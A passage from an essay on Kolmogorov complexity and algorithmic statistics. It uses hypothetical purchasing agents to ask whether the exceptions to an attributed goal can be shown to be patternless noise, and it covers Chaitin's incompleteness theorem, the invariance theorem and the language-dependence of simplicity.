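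Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that the shortest description also gives the best fit. For any limit on complexity, the data are as typical of the set with the shortest two-part description as they are of any other set within that limit, apart from terms that grow only with the logarithm of the data's length. If that description still leaves a conspicuous pattern in its second part, no other model within the limit would eliminate it. The result holds for every individual string and doesn't assume that the true source is among the models.

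They also proved that the curve can take practically any shape, as long as it never falls below the line and the total never rises as α grows. It may stay far above the line for hundreds of bits and then drop to it when the limit rises slightly. An investigator who has tried every short attribution without success therefore can't infer that slightly longer ones will fail too.

### Records with no simple model

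Kolmogorov distinguished two senses in which a string can be random. A string with no short description is random in what he called a "negative" sense. It is random in a positive sense only if it is a typical member of some simple set, which means that its structure function reaches the sufficiency line at a small α and then follows it down. A typical series of fair coin tosses is random in the positive sense because the set of all strings of that length is very simple.

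Some strings are not typical of any simple set. A result by Gács and colleagues implies that some long strings of n bits are not typical, to within about n/3 bits, of any set with a complexity below about n/3 bits. In the most extreme cases, as Vitányi explains, the simplest explanation of the string is the string itself, and almost none of its information is accidental. A two-part description of such a string has no useful boundary between pattern and noise.

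These strings are rare. The set of all n-bit strings is simple, so a string with no simple model can't be typical of that set. It must therefore have a description much shorter than n bits, and few strings do. Kolmogorov doubted that highly complex strings with no simple model occur in nature, because only a complicated random process could be expected to produce them. If he was right, most real records have a simple model that leaves only noise, though it may be hard to find.

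### Two observers and one record

Comparing lengths doesn't always clearly favor one description. Suppose a school's purchasing agent deviates 93 times from "lower price" and 62 times from "lower price unless urgent". Identifying the 62 deviations takes about 331 bits, and the two full descriptions come to 748 and 749 bits. A small change in the number of bits needed to encode "unless urgent" would reverse their order.

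One observer may therefore count 93 of the purchases as noise, and another 62. They also disagree about particular purchases. If the agent took the cheaper offer on an urgent order, only the observer who expects it to pay more for urgent orders counts that purchase as a deviation.

Dennett (1991) discussed disagreements of this kind in *Real Patterns*, where his test for whether data contain a pattern was whether they can be compressed. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, quote his condition that there be "some more efficient way of describing" the data than listing them. Dennett illustrated the test with six pictures of 900 dots each, all made from the same alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, with between 1% and 50% noise. At 50%, no pattern is left, and a description has to list all 900 dots. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, identifying them takes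 about 725 bits, so naming the pattern and listing its errors is still shorter than listing every dot.

Dennett then imagined two people who see different patterns in the same data, each with a different amount of noise. Both could win money by betting against someone who saw no pattern at all. One might prefer a simple pattern with many errors, the other a complicated pattern with few. Dennett applied this to the beliefs people attribute to one another. Two attributions could differ even in what they predict, he argued, without any deeper fact to settle which was correct, and the choice between them would depend on the observer's practical purposes. (A related difficulty in goal inference is that many pairs of a goal and a planner, the procedure that turns the goal into behaviour, can fit the same choices.)

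Even so, patterns aren't a matter of opinion. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, describes Dennett's patterns as regularities that exist objectively because of mathematical facts about compressibility. The two observers' descriptions of the school's agent each save about 250 bits, whichever one an observer prefers. Dennett claims that more than one pattern can pass the test. He gave no reason to think that competing descriptions often save nearly the same number of bits, and the hospital's agent shows that they don't have to, since its two descriptions differ by 192 bits.

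### Do real data compress at all?

The philosopher James McAllister rejected the test itself in *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data* (2003), arguing that real data are incompressible because every data point depends partly on "perturbations", causes that do not reduce to any pattern. In physics, these include dirt, friction, vibration and the habits of the person taking the readings. On his view, scientific laws pick out patterns that the data exhibit with a certain amount of noise, rather than compressing the data.

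Any record can be split into a pattern and noise in endless ways, since one can choose any pattern and call the differences from it noise. If none of these patterns shortens the record, length gives no reason to prefer one of them. McAllister earlier criticised the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward on similar grounds. They held that the world contains relatively few phenomena, while data contain many patterns. He objected that they had no coherent way to tell which patterns were evidence of a phenomenon. In his view, nothing in the data singles out one pattern and its noise level, and the investigator chooses between them.

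One of McAllister's examples is Johann Balmer's 1884 formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, reports that the formula agreed with Balmer's data to within one part in 40,000. McAllister called this agreement impressive but denied that the formula compresses the data, because it doesn't generate the measured values exactly.

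A two-part description can use an inexact formula. With an error of at most one part in 40,000, the formula gives roughly the first 14 bits of each wavelength, so only the remaining bits have to be listed. If the formula and its constant took 300 bits to state, the two-part description would be shorter than a plain list after about 22 wavelengths. With only a handful of measurements, McAllister would be right that the formula saves nothing.

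Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe made this kind of reply in 2005. They used minimum message length, a method in which a message states a hypothesis and then encodes the data on the assumption that the hypothesis is true. Wheeler quotes their claim that dozens if not hundreds of papers had applied the method to real data, in fields from psychiatry and protein structure to wildfire prediction. They regarded each of these papers as a counterexample to McAllister. Suñé and Martínez mention the more familiar difficulty that ordinary lossless file formats shorten photographs and sound recordings, which are surely empirical data.

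Twardy, Gardner and Dowe also argued that patterns can be ranked by message length. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits to state a hypothesis with prior probability p, and −log₂ q bits to state data with probability q under that hypothesis. The total is −log₂(p × q), so the hypothesis with the shortest message also has the highest probability given the data. For the hospital's agent, a difference of 192 bits would mean odds of 2¹⁹² to 1 in favour of the clause about urgency. Those odds are right only if a clause's length in characters reflects how improbable it was beforehand. That is doubtful, but no reasonable prior would outweigh the 304 bits the clause removes from the residual.

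In *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data* (2005), McAllister answered that these messages are not algorithmic compressions. Wheeler reports two of his reasons. First, such a message must give the error for every data point, so for infinite data the list of errors is also infinite, and the message is no shorter than the original. Second, a code that lists something for each data point is only "enumerative compression", which McAllister considered fundamentally different from algorithmic compression.

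Neither reason is convincing. Wheeler replies that nobody has established that the universe contains infinitely much data. Even if it did, the saving would continue at every stage. If the company's agent kept deviating independently at a rate of 9.3% forever, the list of its deviations would never end, but it would take less than half a bit per purchase instead of one. An actual agent's record is finite in any case. The distinction between kinds of compression fails because, under Kolmogorov's definition, a program's length includes any list inside it. A rule with a list of exceptions is such a program, so if it is shorter than the data, the data are compressible.

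McAllister's claim is much more plausible if it means that no law reproduces raw data exactly without a list of errors. This is true of the hospital's record, since no short attribution predicts all 1,000 choices. But Twardy, Gardner and Dowe can accept this. They disagree only in holding that a description can include a list of errors and still count as a compression. Without the premise that it can't, McAllister has no argument that all patterns have equal status.

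The premise about perturbations is also questionable. Urgency looks like a perturbation to someone who considers only prices, yet it accounts for 73 of the hospital agent's 93 deviations in a perfectly regular way. Wheeler makes a similar point with a row of cells, each on or off, that follow one short rule. Starting with a single cell on, the rule produces a complicated mixture of order and apparent disorder. Data from a few cells may be hard to compress even though the rule and the starting state describe the entire system very briefly.

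McAllister could still insist that message length settles only one question. It ranks models of a given record, but somebody has to decide what to record. Gács and colleagues accept that the relevant information in a painting may be the image, the brush strokes or some finer detail, depending on one's interest. If the hospital's order book had not shown which orders were urgent, the clause would have been useless to the recipient.

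### Patterns a record cannot do without

Even if one model gives the shortest description, the others might still capture real patterns. Suñé and Martínez argue that choosing the best two-part description is a different task from identifying patterns. The description must account for the entire record, whereas scientists usually study only part of its regularity. Geneticists, for example, study stretches of DNA in which the base C is followed by G unusually often. Knowing where these stretches are is valuable, even though it isn't enough to reconstruct a genome.

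Their other objection is that some patterns consist partly of noise. In certain regions of the worm *C. elegans*'s DNA, clusters of the bases A and T recur about every ten bases, and they seem to help keep inserted genes active. Suñé and Martínez think the choice of ten bases rather than twenty is probably partly an accident, so a two-part description would count the spacing as noise. This seems mistaken, because stating a recurring spacing once in the model shortens the description of every repetition, even if the spacing first arose by accident.

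Suñé and Martínez propose a test that doesn't require a complete description. A pattern Q that carries information about a dataset D is dispensable if there is another pattern P that meets two conditions:

- K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P), so that Q adds nothing for someone who already has P.
- K(P) < K(Q), so that P is the simpler of the two.

On this definition, a pattern is real if it is indispensable for at least one dataset. Only data from actual research qualify, because otherwise anyone could make any random string a real pattern by writing it down twice and calling the result a dataset.

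The test is meant to exclude patterns padded with noise. Suppose a dataset contains the same long random passage twice. That passage is a useful pattern because a description needs to spell it out only once. Adding an equally long stretch of unrelated noise to the passage makes a longer pattern that is no more useful. This padded version also counts as real under an earlier definition by the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, but the new definition excludes it because the passage alone can replace it.

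For the hospital's agent, the test would reject an attribution that added an irrelevant sentence about the weather to "lower price unless urgent". It wouldn't reject "lower price" in favour of "lower price unless urgent". The longer attribution includes all the information in the shorter one, but fails the second condition because it isn't simpler. The shorter attribution can't replace the longer one either, because it leaves out urgency. An accountant who predicts the agent's purchases from prices alone is therefore relying on a real pattern and will be right 907 times in 1,000. He would be wrong only if he concluded that the other 93 purchases have no pattern.

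## Why no procedure can certify that a residual has no pattern

The urgent orders show that the hospital agent's exceptions have a pattern. Nobody has found a similar explanation for the company agent's 93 exceptions. To establish that none exists, a defender of the goal attribution would have to show that no program much shorter than 442 bits can pick out those exceptions. Only finitely many programs are that short, but no program can check them all for every string, and for long strings we can't even prove that no much shorter program exists.

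### Berry's paradox as a program

*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) presents Berry's paradox using the phrase "the smallest natural number which cannot be defined by twelve English words". The phrase has twelve words, so it defines a number that supposedly cannot be defined in twelve words. This causes no trouble in mathematics because "defined by English words" is too vague. But if we replace English definitions with computer programs, the paradox becomes a proof that no program computes K.

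Suppose some program computes K(x) for every string x and is 100,000 bits long. We can use it as a subroutine in a longer program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is more than a million bits. Such a string must exist, because only finitely many programs have a million bits or fewer.

The longer program consists of the subroutine (about 100,000 bits), the number 1,000,000 (20 bits), and instructions for searching and printing (perhaps 1,000 bits), for a total of about 101,000 bits. Yet it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the subroutine can't exist.

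A larger subroutine would not help. If it took ten million bits, we could search for a string of complexity above a billion, and writing "a billion" takes only 30 bits. In Grünwald and Vitányi's general version, the program that finds a string of complexity at least m has length at most 2 log₂ m plus a constant, which is less than m once m is large enough.

Shen proves that if a program gives guaranteed minimums for K(x), those minimums can never exceed some fixed number, however complex the strings are. If they could, a short program could try strings until it found one with a guaranteed minimum above a million, and print it. But a string that a short program can print has low complexity, so the guarantee would be false. An investigator therefore can't certify more than a fixed amount of complexity, even with a cautious program that gives no useful answer for most strings.

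### Approaching K from above

Upper limits on K(x) are much easier to find, since the length of any program that prints x is one. To lower the limit, one can run all the shorter programs. Some of them never stop, so one runs each for one step, then each for two steps, and so on, recording the shortest program that has printed x so far.

At first, the shortest program found that prints x may be one that contains x in full. The estimate falls whenever a shorter program prints x. It is always a whole number and can't fall below K(x), so it changes only finitely many times and eventually equals K(x).

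Nothing marks the moment when this happens. Some of the shorter programs will still be running, and one of them may eventually print x. We can't always calculate how long to wait, because the search would then compute K, which is impossible. Grünwald and Vitányi call the search "excessively slow" and quote Barron and Cover's description of its eventual success, "You know, but you do not know you know". An investigator whose search has been stuck at 442 bits for ten years therefore can't tell whether a shorter program exists.

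### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

These results rule out a single program that works for every string. In the early 1970s Chaitin showed that proofs have a similar limit, which applies even to a proof designed for the investigator's one residual.

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof for which a program can list every theorem. Chaitin's theorem shows that for any consistent formal system with basic arithmetic, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove "K(x) is greater than L" for any particular string x, even though the statement is true of all but finitely many strings.

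To prove this, consider a program that lists the system's theorems until it finds one of the form "K(x) is greater than L", and then prints x. Suppose the program takes 50,000 bits, not counting the value of L. If L is 100,000, specifying it takes another 17 bits, for a total of 50,017. If the system had a theorem of this form, the program would eventually find it and print x. The complexity of x would then be at most 50,017, contradicting the theorem that it is greater than 100,000.

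So the theorem would be false, which rules it out in any system whose theorems are all true. But consistency is enough, as *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) states. The program's run is a finite calculation that basic arithmetic can verify, so the system would also prove that the string's complexity is at most 100,000, and would therefore be inconsistent.

*On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* adds that one can compute a suitable L from the system, but that no single algorithm can produce, for every such system, a string whose complexity exceeds L but cannot be proved to. Tossing a coin can produce such a string with near certainty. Shen estimates that L need be no more than about 100,000 for most natural choices of system and programming language. A million coin tosses will almost certainly give a string with a complexity far above that, but neither formal arithmetic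 nor set theory can prove this.

The company agent's residual has 1,000 bits, so this estimate doesn't rule out a proof that its complexity is greater than, say, 430 bits. Such a proof would have to exclude about 2⁴³¹ programs, including any that run forever. If the agent made a million purchases and 9.3% of them were exceptions scattered without pattern, the residual would have a complexity of about 446,000 bits. By Shen's estimate, nobody could prove in set theory that its complexity was even above 100,000 bits.

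### What Chaitin's constant doesn't measure

Chaitin took his theorem to show that L reflects how much information the axioms contain. He said that one can't derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) still says that L is roughly the complexity of the system. On this reading, if set theory had a complexity of 5,000 bits, it would contain no proof that any particular 6,000-bit string had a complexity above 5,000 bits.

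Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, argues that this reading is false. He numbers all programs from zero and defines the complexity of a string as the number of the first program that prints it. He then shows that the limit depends on which numbering we choose. Let program zero search set theory for a proof that some string has a complexity above zero, and print that string. If there were such a proof, program zero would print the string, so the string's complexity would be zero. With this numbering, the limit is therefore zero for set theory, and also for the weakest arithmetic. He can also make the limit as high as he likes by giving the first numbers to programs that obviously print nothing.

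Raatikainen admits that these numberings are bizarre, but he has a better argument that applies to all of them. The smallest number that works as the limit depends on the first program that runs forever but can't be proved to do so in the system. The system can't rule this program out as a description of x without proving that it never prints x. If we add to a very weak arithmetic finitely many true axioms, each stating that a certain program never stops, we can raise its limit above that of second-order arithmetic, which is more than strong enough for ordinary mathematics. The enlarged system would still prove hardly anything of mathematical interest.

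Complicated axioms needn't be powerful either. Raatikainen's example is an enormous, irregular list of equations of the form n = n, all of which follow from the single axiom that everything equals itself. He suspects that people confuse the number Chaitin's proof supplies, which is only large enough, with the smallest number that would work.

This criticism seems correct. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports similar objections from van Lambalgen and Fallis, and *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Porter, 2021) concludes that a more promising defence of Chaitin's reading also fails. These objections do not affect the theorem itself. Stronger axioms may let an investigator prove more about complex residuals, but every consistent system he could adopt has some limit.

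### Why finding a pattern is different from excluding one

If someone claims that the hospital's agent chooses the lower price unless the order is urgent, with 20 exceptions, anyone can check the claim by reconstructing the purchases from the description, comparing them with the record and counting the description's bits. The check is the same whether the pattern was found by careful analysis or by a lucky guess.

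If K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, is at most n, then running a program of n bits or fewer that prints x proves it. Proving that K(x) is greater than n requires showing that no program of n bits or fewer prints x, including programs that never stop, so no single run can establish it. An investigator can therefore prove that a residual has a pattern but usually can't prove that it has none.

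In practice, investigators use file compressors such as gzip. Grünwald and Vitányi defend this by arguing that many compressors reduce most strings of interest to a length close to K(x). *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (Zenil, 2020) is more critical, because the popular compressors detect only statistical regularities such as repetition. The simplest kind replaces each run of a repeated digit with its length and the digit. Zenil applies it to 111233411123341112334, which is 1112334 written three times. The result has 24 digits, three more than the original, because the method encodes runs but not repeated blocks. Better compressors keep a dictionary of earlier blocks, so they can detect this kind of repetition in longer strings.

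Those compressors still can't find the pattern in the digits of π, which have a short program but no known statistical regularity. Suppose the purchasing agent reads the digits of π three at a time and takes the more expensive offer whenever they form a number from 000 to 092. Over many purchases, it would presumably deviate about 9.3% of the time, with no obvious order. A compressor would treat the deviations as independent, although a short program could predict every one. (The pseudorandom generators in ordinary software create the same difficulty.)

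A compressor's failure to shorten the residual can still be informative. If the agent deviated in long bursts, or on every eleventh purchase, a good compressor would probably detect it, so a failure is evidence against those explanations. It isn't evidence against the explanation involving π, because the compressor would fail in that case too. Similarly, statistical tests for streaks, cycles and drift can each exclude a kind of pattern with some confidence, but a residual that passes them all could still have a pattern that none was designed to detect. Zenil notes that low entropy shows that a string isn't random, but high entropy doesn't show that it is.

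Zenil, who develops alternatives himself, recommends methods based on how likely a randomly chosen program is to print the string. Picking digits at random has a 1 in 10²⁴⁰⁰ chance of producing 2,400 digits of π, but a random program is far more likely to produce them because a short program can print them. Such methods can look for patterns that compressors miss, though they have to limit the search in other ways.

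### Can data show that a process is random?

Barrett and Huttegger (2019), in *Quantum Randomness and Underdetermination*, argue that even unlimited data would not be enough to certify that a sequence has no pattern. Their example is a physicist who measures the spins of an endless series of particles and records each result as 0 or 1. Standard quantum mechanics implies that the results are random, with equal chances of 0 and 1. If they came out 01010101…, the physicist would have excellent evidence against that claim, even though half the results were 0 and half were 1.

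Evidence that a sequence is random is harder to get. Suppose a program could read any finite number of bits from an infinite sequence, and printed "yes" for the random sequences and for no others. Given a random sequence, it would print "yes" after reading finitely many bits, perhaps the first 10,000. If all the later bits were replaced with 0s, the program would read the same 10,000 bits and print "yes" again, even though the new sequence isn't random.

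Barrett and Huttegger then imagine a different law of nature, under which the results always form a sequence that is random by Schnorr's definition but not by Martin-Löf's. A fair coin has zero probability of producing such a sequence, so under this law the results wouldn't be independent tosses. But no finite set of results could reveal that, since any finite string can be the beginning of either kind of sequence. Even with the complete sequence, no program could reliably tell the two kinds apart, for the same reason as before. Assuming the data are statistically uniform lets the physicist learn the long-run proportion of 1s from a finite sample, but doesn't help distinguish these laws. Barrett and Huttegger conclude that the physicist can have no empirical evidence that the results are random.

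This conclusion is too strong if it means that data never support chance over any alternative. A long record with no visible pattern is good evidence against a law that predicts alternating results. But no record can favour chance over a rival that makes the same predictions about every finite record. Barrett and Huttegger say they see no reason to believe in their alternative law, though they think an open-minded investigator can't give it a probability of zero. For anyone studying a finite residual, the agent that follows π is a more realistic worry, because someone who guessed its rule could predict its next deviation.

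Eagle has proposed a notion of randomness that we could have evidence for. An event is random for a predictor if the predictor's knowledge of the current situation doesn't improve on the probabilities given by the predictor's theory. Physicists have plenty of evidence that they can't improve on the quantum probabilities. Barrett and Huttegger object that this makes randomness depend on the abilities of physicists, when quantum mechanics is supposed to describe the world. Their objection has less force for the purchasing agent, because someone who only wants to forecast its purchases may be content to know that nobody can yet predict the exceptions, as long as they don't claim that the exceptions have no pattern.

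### If the source is known to be chance

One reply is that we sometimes know where the data came from. An engineer may have built the purchasing agent to consult a physical source of randomness before each purchase and take the more expensive offer with a probability of 9.3%. By the counting argument, the odds are then about a million to one against the residual having a description 20 or more bits shorter than expected. The engineer can be confident of this without examining the residual.

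*The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) examines whether mathematicians could use this kind of confidence to obtain new axioms. A mathematician could toss a coin n times to get a string x, then add the axiom that the complexity of x is at least n − 1,000. The axiom has a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of being false, and if n is large enough, nobody could have proved it. Mathematicians could add many such axioms, and the probability that they lead to any false theorem would be at most the sum of the probabilities that the individual axioms are false.

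This method gives near certainty that a string is incompressible, but little else. Bienvenu and colleagues show that any statement chosen in advance that the method proves with probability greater than the total risk was already provable without the new axioms. The axioms can make some proofs much shorter if two classes of computational problem are different, as most researchers believe.

For the purchasing agent, the main drawback is that the engineer must already know that chance produces the deviations. A defender of the goal attribution who starts with only the residual doesn't know this, and can't assume it to prove that there is no pattern. Even knowing that the source is random doesn't settle every case, because coin tosses can produce series with obvious patterns, as Chaitin (1975) points out.

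### If programs have a time limit

Another reply is that a description doesn't matter in practice if it takes longer than the age of the universe to run. If we count only programs that finish within t steps, we can run every program up to a given length for t steps and may find that none of them prints the residual. Shen uses the same limit to define his successive estimates of K(x), each of which is computable.

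Berry's paradox doesn't rule this out. A short program can search for the first string that no program of up to a million bits prints within t steps. But it has to run each of those programs for t steps, so it takes more than t steps itself. That puts it over the time limit, so it doesn't count as a description of the string and there is no contradiction.

The search is finite but grows quickly with program length. A computer testing a trillion programs a second would need about four weeks to try every program of up to 60 bits. It would need more than 10¹⁰⁸ years to show that the company agent's residual has no description of 425 bits or fewer.

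The result is also weaker than the original claim, because it allows for patterns that take too long to compute. Porter suggests reading Chaitin's theorem as a trade-off of this kind, in which we can't certify that anything is random if our definition of randomness is strong enough. A time limit weakens the definition so that we can certify that something meets it, at least for very short programs. The agent that follows π would probably pass the four-week search, since 60 bits is less than eight characters of text, hardly enough to describe how to compute π and turn its digits into purchases.

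## How the description language changes what counts as noise

The length of the shortest description depends on the description language, so whether a residual counts as patternless depends on it too. For example, in a language with a built-in command for the digits of π, 60 bits might be enough to describe the agent that follows π. The invariance theorem limits how much the shortest length can vary between languages, but for a record of only 1,000 choices, that limit can be too loose to help.

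### Two languages differ by at most a translator

A programming language is universal if it can express every program that any other language can. The invariance theorem concerns two such languages. If K₁(x) and K₂(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs for a string x in each of them, there is a number c such that, for every x:

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

The number c depends on the two languages but not on x.

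Grünwald and Vitányi prove this with LISP and Java. One can write a translator in LISP that runs any Java program. Suppose it is 50,000 bits long. Putting it in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program that prints x, so the complexity of x in LISP is at most 50,000 bits more than in Java. A translator in the other direction gives the opposite bound, so the two complexities differ by at most c, the length of the longer translator.

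The proof assumes that one can put the translator in front of a program without changing the program, so the theorem applies only to universal languages that allow this. A version of Java that required every bit to be typed twice would still be universal, but every program would be twice as long, so no fixed c would cover the difference. Zenil also mentions a machine on which the length of a program depends partly on how many nonzero digits the string has, which can change even the ranking of strings by complexity. Such machines are artificial, but he considers it an open question whether a natural model of computing could have the same defect.

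The choice of language doesn't affect whether an infinite sequence is random. A sequence is random if there is a fixed limit on how many bits a description can save on any of its opening segments, and by the theorem, changing the language changes each saving by at most c. For a single finite string, c may be larger than the string's length, so the choice can matter. Grünwald and Vitányi call the theory "inherently asymptotic" and think that stating the complexity of one particular string means little.

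### A one-bit program for any residual

There is no general bound on c. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains how to build a long program into a language so that a very short program runs it. In an example from Markus Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, s is the result of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, s almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits. A second machine prints s when its program is 0. If the program starts with 1, the second machine runs the rest exactly as the ordinary machine would.

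The second machine is universal, and nearly every program is only one bit longer on it than on the ordinary machine. Yet the complexity of s falls from about a million bits to one. This is consistent with the invariance theorem because a translator that lets the ordinary machine simulate the second one has to contain s, so the theorem's constant c is about a million bits.

The same trick works for any residual of 1,000 bits, however disorderly. It also works in reverse. *Towards a stable definition* considers a machine built so that a row of n zeros is more complex than any other string of n bits. On that machine, an agent that never deviated would have the most complex residual possible. The theorem prevents this from holding as n grows. The shortest description of a row of n zeros can be at most c bits longer on that machine than on an ordinary one, where it is little longer than a description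 of the number n. Most long strings need far longer descriptions.

### The company agent's rule

The company's purchasing agent follows a rule after all: it reads one decimal digit of π for each purchase and takes the more expensive offer whenever the digit is 0. This rule is simpler than the one about groups of three digits imagined earlier. The agent's first five deviations are on purchases 32, 50, 54, 65 and 71, and it deviates on 93 of the first 1,000 purchases.

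The rule predicts every choice the agent made, but it may not shorten the description. Listing the exceptions takes 452 bits. Using the rule instead means including a way to compute π. *Computing Pi in C* analyses a 160-character program by Dik Winter that prints 800 digits. Changing two of its numbers would extend the output past 1,000 digits without adding a character. At eight bits a character, the program takes 1,280 bits. Testing each digit for zero might take another 20 characters, for a total of about 1,440 bits.

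Suppose two people agree that a description may be either a list of exceptions or a C program, with one extra bit at the start to show which. In their language, the list is nearly 1,000 bits shorter than the program. The list would still be shorter with a more compact code for the characters, since the program's 180 characters take 900 bits even at five bits each. A shorter C program for the rule may exist, but it would have to fit in 56 characters to match the list. If they allowed only C programs, the list would need its own program to unpack it, and the two descriptions would be much closer in length.

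Now suppose they add a command to the language, so that "pi[n]" gives the nth decimal of π. The test "pi[n]==0" has eight characters, so it takes 64 bits. Adding 10 bits for the number of purchases gives 74.

In the first language, no known description of the residual is much shorter than the 446 bits expected for independent exceptions, so the residual looks like noise. In the second, the residual has a randomness deficiency of about 370 bits, so almost all of it is pattern. The second language differs from the first only by including a routine for computing π, but that routine, written in C, is longer than the entire record.

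A longer record reduces the difference. If one digit in ten is a 0, as mathematicians believe is true of π in the long run, the list grows by about 0.47 bits per purchase. The rule grows only by the few bits needed to state a larger number of purchases.

| Purchases | List of exceptions | Rule in C | Rule with π built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 452 bits | about 1,440 bits | 74 bits |
| 3,100 | about 1,460 bits | about 1,460 bits | 76 bits |
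| 10,000 | about 4,700 bits | about 1,460 bits | 78 bits |

After roughly 3,100 purchases, using the rule also gives a shorter description in C. From then on, users of either language have reason to say that the deviations follow a pattern, though they disagree about how many bits the rule saves.

### Which deviations look alike

The choice of vocabulary for a description also raises the same difficulty. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Before that date, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", although the two have different implications for the color of emeralds first examined later.

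The date in the definition of "grue" does not by itself show that the word is contrived. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before the date and green things otherwise, would need the date to define "green".

The hospital's agent, which pays more for urgent orders, is an example of how the description language affects whether a residual counts as noise. Suppose the hospital's staff sort orders into "urgine" and "routent", and the order book uses only these words. An order is urgine if it is urgent and among the first 500, or routine and among the last 500. All other orders are routent.

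In ordinary words, the clause " unless urgent" took 112 bits and removed 304 bits from the list of exceptions. The hospital's staff would have to write something like " unless urgine to order 500, then routent", which is 41 characters, or 328 bits. That is more than the clause removes, so they would do better to leave it out and treat all 93 expensive purchases as noise. A shorter wording might narrowly reverse this, but the 73 urgent purchases, which seem alike to an English speaker, would still belong to two different classes in the staff's vocabulary.

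The staff would also disagree with an English speaker about which agents are consistent. If an agent paid more for urgent orders up to number 500 and for routine orders after that, the staff could describe its policy with "unless urgine". They would think the real agent was the one that changed its policy halfway through.

Philosophers have met this problem when trying to say what a law of nature is. *Simplicity, Language-Dependency and the Best System Account of Laws* (Wheeler 2016) discusses David Lewis's view that the laws are the axioms of whichever true system best balances simplicity and information. Lewis saw that one can make any system S look simple by introducing a predicate F that applies to everything in a world where S is true, and to nothing in any other world. The single axiom "everything is F" then implies all that S implies. Someone could make the description of the company's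 agent look simple in the same way, by calling the 93 exceptional purchases "blick" and saying that the agent minimises cost unless the purchase is blick.

Lewis's remedy was to allow only words for "perfectly natural" properties, presumably including green but not grue. Wheeler reports Bas van Fraassen's objection to this. Suppose scientists have an excellent theory stated in natural terms, and a newcomer offers a simpler and more informative one in other terms. The scientists would regard this as progress, so they can't learn which terms are natural from the methods they use to choose theories. The objection seems right, and it applies to agents too, since nothing in the hospital's record shows that "urgent" is a natural word and "urgine" is not.

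### Paying for the translator

If changing the language can make any residual count as pattern or noise, calling it noise may seem to have no content. Other philosophers, including Barry Loewer, Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender, let scientists revise their vocabulary as they go. Wheeler agrees but objects that they never explain how scientists with different vocabularies could settle which theory is better. He proposes that a scientist who uses language A compare the length of her own theory with the combined length of her rival's theory and a program that translates it into A. If the combined length is shorter, she has to accept that his theory is better by her own standards.

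Counting the translator's length removes the trivial cases. A machine with the residual built into it can print the residual from a one-bit program, but the translator has to contain the list of exceptions, so the total description is no shorter. The word "blick" fails for the same reason, because anyone who doesn't know the word needs the list to understand it. Wheeler instead argues that scientists ignore Lewis's F because nobody can construct a translator for it. That explanation seems unnecessary, because Lewis defined F by means of S. A translator could therefore contain S, which would make the total longer than S alone.

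Some changes of language add very little to the length of a description. In his later paper, Wheeler quotes an example from McAllister, in which three readings of 999, 1,000 and 1,001 units seem closely related. Moving the zero point of the scale turns them into −1, 0 and 1, and McAllister thought the correlation then appears weak. But converting between the scales requires only the number 1,000, which takes about 10 bits to specify however many readings there are, so a pattern that saves hundreds of bits on one scale will save nearly as many on the other.

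A pattern that saves s bits in one language saves at least s − c in another, where c is the length of the translator. For the company agent's first 1,000 purchases, having π built in saves 378 bits compared with the list, but the translator takes about 1,280, so the list is still shorter for a C user. After 10,000 purchases the saving is over 4,600 bits, and the description using π is shorter even with the translator included. Likewise, defining "urgent" would shorten the hospital staff's description if the agent kept to its policy for several thousand more orders.

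Under Wheeler's test, someone has to abandon a language only when there are enough data. Until then, each side can describe the data more briefly in its own words, because it would have to define the other side's. If "urgine" switched its meaning at order 1,001 rather than 501, the first 1,000 orders would fit "unless urgent" and "unless urgine" equally well. An English speaker would have to add a definition of "urgine", and an urgine speaker would have to add one of "urgent".

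### The search for a privileged language

Everyone could agree to use one very small language, whose definition would leave little room to hide anything. A popular candidate is the binary lambda calculus of John Tromp, who co-wrote *Algorithmic Statistics*. It has only three kinds of expression: variables, function definitions, and applications of one expression to another. An interpreter for the language, written in the language itself, takes little more than 200 bits, which is too short to hide an arbitrary list of 442 bits.

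This convention is sensible and would exclude the contrived machines, but it wouldn't settle close cases. If someone wrote the π rule in the binary lambda calculus in fewer than 440 bits, the company agent's first 1,000 purchases would have a pattern in that language but not in C, even though nobody designed either language with π in mind.

How small a language is also depends on the language used to measure it. A language with the list of exceptions as a basic command would count as small when measured in itself, because an interpreter for it written in that language could be short, needing only one command for the list.

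Müller looked for a standard that avoids this circularity. He noticed that his contrived machine needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary one, whereas the ordinary one needs a million bits to imitate the contrived one. Perhaps the natural computers are those that other computers can imitate with few bits.

To make this precise, Müller imagined feeding random bits to a universal computer. After reading a bit, a computer processes the rest of its input as some computer would, possibly a different one. Each bit is therefore a step from one computer to another, and he considered only steps that lead to universal computers. If this random walk spent a definite share of its time at each computer in the long run, those shares could serve as weights in an average over all computers, and contrived ones would count for very little.

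Müller proved that there are no such shares. He constructed a chain of universal computers M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, where Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all 0s, the walk goes to an ordinary universal computer, and otherwise it goes to the next computer in the chain. The chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at the first computer, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on. The chance of never leaving is the product

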